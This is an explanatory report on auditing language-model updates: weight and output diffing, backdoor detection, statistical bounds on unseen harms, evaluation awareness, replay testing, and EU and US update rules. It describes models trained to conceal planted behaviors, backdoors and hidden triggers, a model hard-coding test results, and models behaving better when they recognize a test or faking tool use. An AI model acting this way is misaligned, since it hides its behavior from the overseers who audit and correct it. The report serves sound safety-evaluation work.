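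As a baseline, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in ordinary chat. At least one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best of the added tools, in which another language model writes varied openings and the model under test continues them as plain text. None of these tools uses the earlier version.

Naphade and colleagues' weight method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the term with the largest singular value in each matrix's delta. The assessor adds the result to the base model and questions the new model. In the team's first experiments, 15 prompts asked the model to confess to unusual traits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. The method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models trained on documents, but 18% to 38% on models trained on transcripts.

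Naphade and colleagues report that the output method, adversarial decoding, performs as well as the weight method. Adversarial decoding is a form of logit amplification that compares the fine-tune with a reference model. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model. The researchers call it a black-box method, but it needs access to logits.

On this benchmark, comparing weights worked no better than comparing outputs. But two methods with the same overall success rate may succeed on different models, and if so, an assessor would find more by running both.

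Neither method does much better than examining the new version alone. On document-trained models, the text-continuation tool, which examines only the new version, reached 86.6% with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. The weight method scored higher, at 85% to 98%, but its guesses came from GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, which may account for part of the gap. Half of the models were trained on documents and half on transcripts, so the weight method's overall success rate must be between about 52% and 68%. Perplexity differencing did better, at 73%, but it may also have used a different agent.

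### Why did the weight method work on only half of the models?

The team's explanation is that the largest term of the delta contains the planted behavior and the smaller ones contain the concealment. Suppose a matrix's delta has two terms, with singular values 5 and 2. If the first came from training on the documents and the second from the concealment training, dropping the second would leave a model that has the behavior but no longer conceals it. AuditBench suits this approach because its makers trained the behavior and the concealment as two separate LoRA adapters and added them together.

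The stable rank measures how dominant the first term is:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

In the example, the stable rank is 29/25, or 1.16. Most of the matrices the team examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, and it tended to be higher in the transcript-trained models. But training doesn't necessarily put the behavior in one term and the concealment in another, and the team calls the idea speculative.

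A simpler explanation is that the documents describe the behavior in words, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed about 59% of the time and transcript-trained models about 10%. Removing the concealment can't make a model report a behavior it could never describe. The method also did worse on behaviors that depend on context, such as inserting hidden messages only when the model believes it is producing training data, though it did well on behaviors that show up in most conversations.

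If the problem is the structure of the delta, keeping more terms might help, but if the problem is instead that the model can't describe its behavior, the assessor needs prompts that elicit the behavior.

A test on another model, the version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, somewhat supports the first explanation. The investigator had only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the beliefs. It identified none when the method used one term per matrix, and three when it used two or three terms. The stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench, as one would expect from a model that had learned many things at once.

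### A clue is not yet a finding

AuditBench also shows that an agent can have a useful clue and still fail to reach the correct conclusion. One of its models cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

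The gap matters for the scale that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, because a word in the top ten counts as a success on that scale regardless of how an assessor would have interpreted it. On AuditBench, the tools that read or changed activations could help the agent, but the best tools overall worked with text. For instance, none of the activation tools helped the agent discover that one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When a text tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained.

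Clues can also mislead. One tool changed the model's activations to make it more honest, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An assessor who gets a list of suspicious tokens from a weight delta could lose time in the same way, so the methods should be compared by how often the assessor reaches the right conclusion with each.

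### Do these results carry over to a real release?

Researchers planted a behavior in every model in these comparisons through narrow training. Full post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant, teaches many things at once. In the Qwen backdoors, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoored behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and they warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune the backdoor might not be among the top singular directions.

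Suppose a matrix's delta has 30 terms from the intended training, with singular values between 5 and 10, and one term from a backdoor, with a singular value of 2. A method that uses only the 4 largest terms, or even the 20 largest, will miss the backdoor. Truncating the delta to its largest term would keep only an intended change.

Output methods face a similar problem, since tokens from the intended changes can fill the list. But an assessor can exclude many unrelated changes by giving both versions text about one subject, such as medicine or weapons. The weight delta doesn't depend on the subject, although the assessor can choose which conversations to compare with the delta's directions.

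Mixing in unrelated training data makes the test somewhat more realistic, and it weakened the signal that activation methods rely on. When Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on models trained this way, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of unrelated to relevant text, and its tokens helped an agent more. This is good evidence that comparing outputs finds more than comparing activations, but the experiment did not include a method that compares weights.

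The most direct evidence on realism comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion weights each: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk using seven methods, adjusted so that it appeared about equally often with each. If detection depended only on how strongly a model shows a behavior, the quirk should have been about equally easy to detect in all seven versions.

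For most combinations of quirk and detection technique, the quirk was substantially easier to detect in some versions of the model than in others. The order of difficulty changed across quirks, techniques and models, so no training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data from OLMo 2's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Quirks trained this way were often among the hardest to detect. Detection was generally even harder in models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses.

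All four main detection techniques in that study read activations, so the size of the effect on weight and output methods is unknown. AuditBench suggests it can be large, since the same weight method fell from at least 85% to at most 38% when the researchers planted the same behaviors with transcripts instead of documents. An assessor who knows only how a method performed on document-trained models could badly overestimate what it would find in a release. The transcript results are probably the better guide, because post-training mostly uses examples and rewards for responses, and seldom uses documents describing the model's behavior.

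## What follows when a comparison finds nothing?

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that a comparison found no dangerous difference. How well this supports the claim depends on what the comparison could have found. For example, Pope and colleagues accepted no hypothesis about an unlearned model on one set of prompts, but another set revealed a side effect. An assessor comparing outputs can calculate how common a behavior could be and still not appear in the sample. There is no such calculation for weights, but identical weights can support a stronger claim than any sample of outputs.

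### How common can an unseen behavior be?

Suppose a new version shows a harmful behavior with probability $p$ on each prompt, and an assessor tries $n$ independent prompts. The chance of never seeing the behavior is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

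If none of 10,000 responses is harmful, the rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 300 harmful responses per million. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many prompts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of responses.

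Drug researchers call this the rule of three, which medical writers first discussed in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no adverse events doesn't prove a drug harmless. It recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

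For language models, how thorough a comparison is depends largely on the judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a judge that recognized only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. If such a judge flags none of 10,000 responses, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.039% instead of 0.03%, because the bound has to be divided by 0.77.

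The number of patients corresponds to the number of independent prompts. An assessor who collects 100 responses to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 responses, but if the behavior depends on the prompt, the sample size is still 100. Even if no response shows the behavior, up to 3% of all prompts could elicit it. Kaplan points out that one evaluation of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, however many responses researchers collect.

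Finding no cases of a behavior in either version is also weak evidence that its rate stayed the same. If neither version shows the behavior in 10,000 responses, its true rate could still have risen from 0.0001% to 0.02%, a 200-fold increase.

### How many prompts does it take to detect a doubling?

If the old version already shows the behavior sometimes, the assessor has to compare two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $n$ independent responses from each version, the standard error of the difference is

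$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference 80% of the time if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% power. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes $7.84\times 0.002995/0.001^2$, or about 23,500 prompts per version. A doubling takes more prompts to detect when the behavior is rarer.

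| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

With the 1,000 prompts that Kempf and colleagues used, an assessor would expect one case from the old version and two from the new one, far too few to tell the rates apart.

Even with 23,500 prompts, the test misses one real doubling in five. An assessor who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm might want a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, which takes about 39,000 prompts. Related prompts raise the number further. In Kaplan's data, similar answers to paraphrases of the same question increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. If the variance triples, the assessor needs about 70,000 prompts instead of 23,500.

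Researchers should therefore report a result that isn't statistically significant with the largest difference the comparison could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For one fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B, this was 3 percentage points in either direction. For some fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, the data could not rule out a change of 5 points, so finding no significant change was weak evidence that there was none.

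### Does the result hold when the settings change?

The Qwen result, which looks reassuring, came from a model with a large hidden change. Kaplan had fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, some with subtly harmful answers and the rest with correct ones. Kaplan then tested whether the model declined chances to gain more resources or access than its task required. The table shows how much more or less often it declined than a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, and how often each model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

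| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Change in points, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same weights did 30 points worse. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning shrank the difference from about 21 points to 5. The training examples contained no reasoning, so the training may have changed mainly how the model answers without it. Whether larger models behave the same way is unknown. Operators shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and an assessor who tests only with reasoning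 on can't extend the result to customers who switch it off.

### When do test prompts fail to represent use?

All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Backdoors violate this assumption. The 0.03% bound can be correct for ordinary users even though someone who knows the trigger can produce the behavior every time.

Agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself, violate the assumption in another way. A typical task can involve hundreds of tool calls, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If each step has a 0.03% chance of causing harm, a 200-step task has about a 6% chance of causing harm. The steps also depend on files, websites and earlier actions that a chat prompt doesn't include.

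Sheahan and Carroll measured how much this matters for OpenAI's models. They had five models write new final responses to conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Kempf and colleagues also used, and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with agentic use, such as lying about tools, the errors in the WildChat-based rates were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

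### What if one version recognizes the test more often?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will look better than its behavior in use. This error cancels out in a comparison only if both versions recognize tests equally often and react in the same way.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves at rate $r$ otherwise. If it recognizes a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is $(1-a)r$. An old version with $a=2\%$ and $r=10\%$ has a measured rate of 9.8%. If the new version has $a=20.6\%$ and $r=12\%$, its measured rate is 9.5%. The comparison shows no deterioration, although the new version misbehaves a fifth more often when it doesn't recognize a test.

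The two values of $a$ come from a real training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI, examined checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 from its reinforcement learning. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this phase contained no alignment training. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some alignment training also at least doubled evaluation awareness. Other pairs of models differ too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested significantly less often than its comparison model, Inkling 1T.

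The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which such thoughts had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognizing a test and acting differently, though it examined the effect on behavior in depth for only one model.

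The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so an assessor has to measure it for the two versions being compared. They can count how often each version mentions being tested, then repeat the comparison with a note like the one in *Value Leakage*. If the note changes the new version's behavior much more than the old one's, a finding of no difference isn't reliable.

Counting mentions can miss awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late checkpoint and the released o3, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model became honest or stopped writing such thoughts down.

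Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concludes more broadly that if a model often notices audits and can hide its misalignment when it does, one should expect a clean audit even from a thoroughly misaligned model. At least one outside evaluator has acted on a similar concern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Kaplan's references identify the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

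### Replaying real conversations

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues test a new version on real conversations before its release. They take a random sample of conversations that users had with an earlier version and cut each one off after a user message. The new version writes the next response, and language models check it for known and new kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real traffic to see whether the test correctly predicted the new version's behavior.

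Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. For replayed conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use. This is good evidence that replay reduces test awareness in ordinary chats.

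Across three updates of GPT-5, when the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with a conventional set of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But its estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. Replay is therefore better at revealing a large change than at ruling out a small one.

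Williams and colleagues also show how to bound the rate of behaviors that nobody has named. They examined about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. They had assumed in advance that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, the chance for each kind has to be below 0.5%. This requires about 20 expected cases, so the bound on each kind's rate is $20/700{,}000$, or about 0.0029%. The rule of three would give 0.0004%, but only if the audit noticed every case.

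The evidence that the audit detects new behaviors comes from one example. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The audit found this behavior when the researchers later applied it to replayed conversations, but it might have missed a subtler one.

The 700,000 conversations also include none from business customers or from developers who use the model through its programming interface, and none with attached files. Replaying conversations before a release can reveal only failures that the sampled conversations elicit. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

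A new model version working as a coding agent can't safely repeat old tasks on live systems, so another language model imitates the tools. The imitation became hard to recognize when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and other records. A language model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that access.

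Some dangerous tasks don't occur in any traffic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from the test environment and awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, because a model can reasonably suspect a test when it receives a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to models.

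Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. With WildChat, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

### What do identical weights show?

Two versions with the same architecture and identical weights compute the same function. An assessor can check that the weights match by comparing the files byte by byte or by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the files do. If the software, system prompt and settings are also the same, both versions have the same distribution of responses to every prompt, including prompts with triggers that nobody has discovered. This establishes only that nothing has changed, so any backdoor in the old version is also in the new one.

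A model's behavior depends as much on the conditions it runs under as on its weight files. Kaplan's 30-point difference arose between two settings of the same weights, and readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the real service. An assessor should therefore also compare the software, the tools and the number format of the weights.

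Two versions can realistically have identical weights when a developer changes only the system prompt, moves a model to other servers or restores an old version, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o.

If the weight delta is not zero, the model's behavior may or may not have changed, and the size of the delta is a poor guide to its effect. But if the changes affect only a component that some inputs never reach, the responses to those inputs can't change. For example, a new image component can't change the responses to text-only prompts.

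The rule of three does not apply when a weight method finds nothing, because the directions it examines are not a random sample of what the model might do. An assessor can instead plant known changes and count how many the method misses. Khilar's method missed none of the 14 ordinary backdoors he planted. If these were independent tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%, since a method with that rate would catch all 14 about 5% of the time ($0.81^{14}$). The backdoors used only six trigger phrases, and counting each phrase as one test raises the bound to 39%. Both bounds apply only to backdoors similar to the ones he planted.

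### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a better detector could remove this uncertainty. They compare models trained honestly with models trained by a procedure that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart noticeably better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms given the complete model.

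Any kind of model can contain a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs would detect, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. A model with such a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. No practical comparison of outputs can therefore rule out every backdoor, whether it uses a million fixed prompts or a diffing agent. Someone with the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

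The white-box results are narrower. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the main one, which concerns a simple type of model that passes its input through a layer of random numbers. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors can't be solved efficiently. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a pretrained language model don't follow such a distribution.

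*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. It relies on a cryptographic technique for making programs unreadable, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory beyond single-layer networks by constructing backdoors for networks with many layers.

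These definitions concern a single model, but someone comparing two releases also has the earlier weights. That helps if the developer claims to have changed nothing, because a planted backdoor would make the delta nonzero. An ordinary update also makes the delta nonzero, so the assessor then has to distinguish an honest delta from a malicious one. The theorems are a reason not to expect a test that works against every attacker, though they don't prove that telling the two apart is impossible for today's language models.

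They also apply only to backdoors that a skilled attacker designs to be hidden, not to every backdoor. Weight methods have found many backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary fine-tuning. The same distinction appears in the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), for backdoors that come from manipulated training data. An assessor can therefore still report that a method found no backdoor of a tested kind and state how often the method misses that kind.

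Evidence that a model has no backdoor has to come from the training process if the developer may have hidden one deliberately. An auditor could repeat the training from the recorded data and code and check that it produces the same weights. The auditor would also have to check that the developer didn't choose the random numbers used in training, because in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, the developer follows the training procedure faithfully and hides the backdoor in those numbers.

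## What must be shown before safety evidence about an old version can be reused for a new one?

Testing a model for severe risks takes time. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and test methods. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can't repeat every test after each update, so it will want to keep the old results and test only what may have changed. Whether that is justified depends on how the old results supported the claim that the old version was safe.

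### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a language model, the main claim might be that version A, used through the company's chat service, gives no substantial help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The developer could support this claim by showing that chemists tested A and found that it gets important steps wrong, that a separate filter blocks most answers about chemical weapons, and that people can reach A only through the chat service, where the company can close suspicious accounts.

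The structure matters when the model changes. If version B gets the chemistry right, the chemists' results no longer support the claim, and the safety case then depends on the filter and the account checks. An assessor who has only a folder of test results can't see this, because nothing in the folder connects a result to the claim it supports.

The European Code requires something close to a safety case. Before releasing a model, the developer must write a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The list is useful for later updates because the developer writes it before having a new version to defend.

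### Four assumptions behind the extension

Extending the case from A to B takes a short argument:

1. A is safe enough in a certain use, with certain safeguards.
2. B differs from A only in certain known ways.
3. None of these differences weakens the argument for A.
4. B is therefore safe enough in the same use, with the same safeguards.

The old safety case establishes the starting point. The rest depends on comparable testing, a bounded change, unchanged safeguards and unchanged use.

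Test results for two versions are comparable if differences between them reflect the models and not the tests. Suppose A solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks when skilled testers gave it good tools, and B solves 30% with poor tools. The scores are equal, but B is probably more capable. The simplest remedy is to rerun some of the old tests on both versions under the same conditions, which is possible only if the developer can still run A.

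A change is bounded if the developer can say how far the new version's behavior may differ from the old version's. Small changes add up over several releases. If each of ten updates raises the rate of harmful advice by 20%, too little for a comparison to detect, the last version gives harmful advice about six times as often as the original ($1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$). The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

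The other two assumptions concern things outside the model. If users send $N$ requests, the model responds harmfully at rate $r$, and the filter misses a share $m$ of the harmful responses, the expected number that reach users is

$$N\times r\times m$$

Suppose version A receives ten million requests, 0.1% of its responses are harmful, and a filter misses 5% of those. Then 500 harmful responses reach users. If version B produces harmful responses at the same rate, but its new writing style causes the filter to miss 15% of them, the number rises to 1,500. If B is also more popular and receives five times as many requests, the number is 7,500. A comparison of the two models without the filter would show no difference in harmfulness.

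The table shows what each kind of comparison can contribute.

| Assumption | Comparing outputs | Analyzing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable testing | Can check it, by running both versions on the same tests | Makes retesting the model unnecessary only if the weights and everything around them are identical |
| Bounded change | Can bound how often a difference occurs on prompts like those sampled | Can show which parts did not change and suggest topics to test |
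| Unchanged safeguards | Can check them, if the safeguards are running during the comparison | Can't assess a separate filter |
| Unchanged use | Can check it only with real traffic after the release | Can't check it |

Weight analysis can help with safeguards that read the model's own activations. If A and B have identical weights in every part of the model up to the layer that such a safeguard reads, the safeguard receives the same activations as before for the same text. The developer still has to check the new responses, because B may write texts that A would not have.

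Neither comparing outputs nor comparing weights can predict how people will use a new version. The developer can restrict that use, for example by offering the new version only through the same service as the old one, or monitor usage and reconsider whether the old evidence still applies when usage changes.

### The European rule for updates

The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

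A developer has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification for the model's safety. This can happen when the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (such as the tools it can use) change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. It can also happen when people start using the model differently, a similar model is involved in a serious incident, or better test methods cast doubt on the old results.

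If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The assessment covers the whole process, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, but the developer can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" instead of repeating them. The Code doesn't provide a test for whether an old result is still appropriate, so the developer has to argue that it is.

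The Code's examples fit most of the four assumptions well. They cover changes in use as well as changes to the model, and they apply whether or not the weights have changed. They would also cover Kaplan's medical fine-tune, whose answers became more harmful when the operator switched off its reasoning. The Code's example is an increase in computation, but a reduction also counts if it materially changes a model's propensities.

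A developer must also send the AI Office, the EU's supervisory body, an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer is exempt if the model has not changed in the relevant ways, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

### When does a model count as "similarly safe or safer"?

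This status lets one model's assessment do part of the work for another. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
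- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
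- The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. Models of different sizes have no weight delta, so the developer could compare only their outputs.

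Passing evidence from an old version to its successor is harder, because developers usually want the successor to be more capable, so its scores will tend to rise. The status is therefore more useful for updates that change a model's style or manner than for those that improve its chemistry or programming. However, benchmark scores are worst at describing changes in style or manner. A rule that scores must not rise makes sense for a test of hacking ability, but it is a poor way to detect whether a model has begun to flatter its users.

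Chance affects the scores too. If two equally capable models are tested on ten independent benchmarks and never tie, the probability that the new one scores higher on none of them is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The rule therefore needs a margin of error, but a margin wide enough to let nearly all equally capable models pass will also let some slightly more capable ones pass. The Code requires the developer to account for measurement errors with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but does not specify the width.

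The condition about known differences has a more serious weakness, because a developer that looks less hard for differences will know of fewer. Comparing outputs and weights would help most here, since either comparison can reveal differences the developer didn't know about. The Code limits the problem by requiring up-to-date evaluations that include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. But it doesn't require the same testing on the old model, and without the old model's responses nobody can tell which unexpected behaviors are new.

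The status also reduces outside scrutiny. A developer normally has to involve independent evaluators before a release and give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model is similarly safe or safer, neither is required for that risk, and the developer need not publish a summary of its report. It still has to explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions, but the evidence that nothing important has changed may come entirely from the developer.

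If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of an incident, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. The Code is less clear about long chains of small updates. It requires a reference model released after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, which should prevent a developer from comparing every version only with the one before. But it doesn't state outright whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment counts as having completed it.

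### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is in force. According to the National Law Review, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include details such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document that many developers publish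 with a model, can serve as the report.

The section doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, part of the RAISE Act, contains almost the same rule. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each point, while California requires a description of how the developer approaches them. The New York section takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor first signed the act in December 2025, and the amended version was signed in March 2026.

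The amending bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the computing power that makes a model a frontier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by treating a lightly trained update as a separate small model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so an outside comparison of two versions before the release doesn't trigger the duty to publish.

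The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. An update that makes a model flatter its users would usually fall outside this definition, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

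A developer that sets its own criterion still has to follow it, so the choice of criterion matters. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The size of the weight delta is a poor guide to changes in behavior, though it would be easy to measure. Benchmark scores mostly measure ability. Treating any change in the weights as substantial would be simple and hard to evade, but it would require a report for trivial updates and miss a new system prompt. A better criterion would first check whether the weights, prompts and tools are identical, then require a small comparison of outputs if any of them differ.

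Both states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This would apply to a published claim that a new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Neither section specifies when it is reasonable to rely on a comparison. A developer would be less likely to mislead anyone if it also reported how large a change its comparison could have missed.

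### Does any rule require a comparison?

None of the three requires a developer to compare weights, and only the European Code requires any comparison of results.

| | European Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to doubt the old justification | Deploying a substantially modified version | The same |
| Who decides first | The developer | The developer, under its own framework | The same |
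| What the developer owes | A new assessment and report, reusing parts that are still appropriate | A public report, with risk summaries from large developers | The same |
| Comparison of outputs | Benchmark scores against a reference model, if the developer claims similar safety | None | None |
| Comparison of weights | None | None | None |

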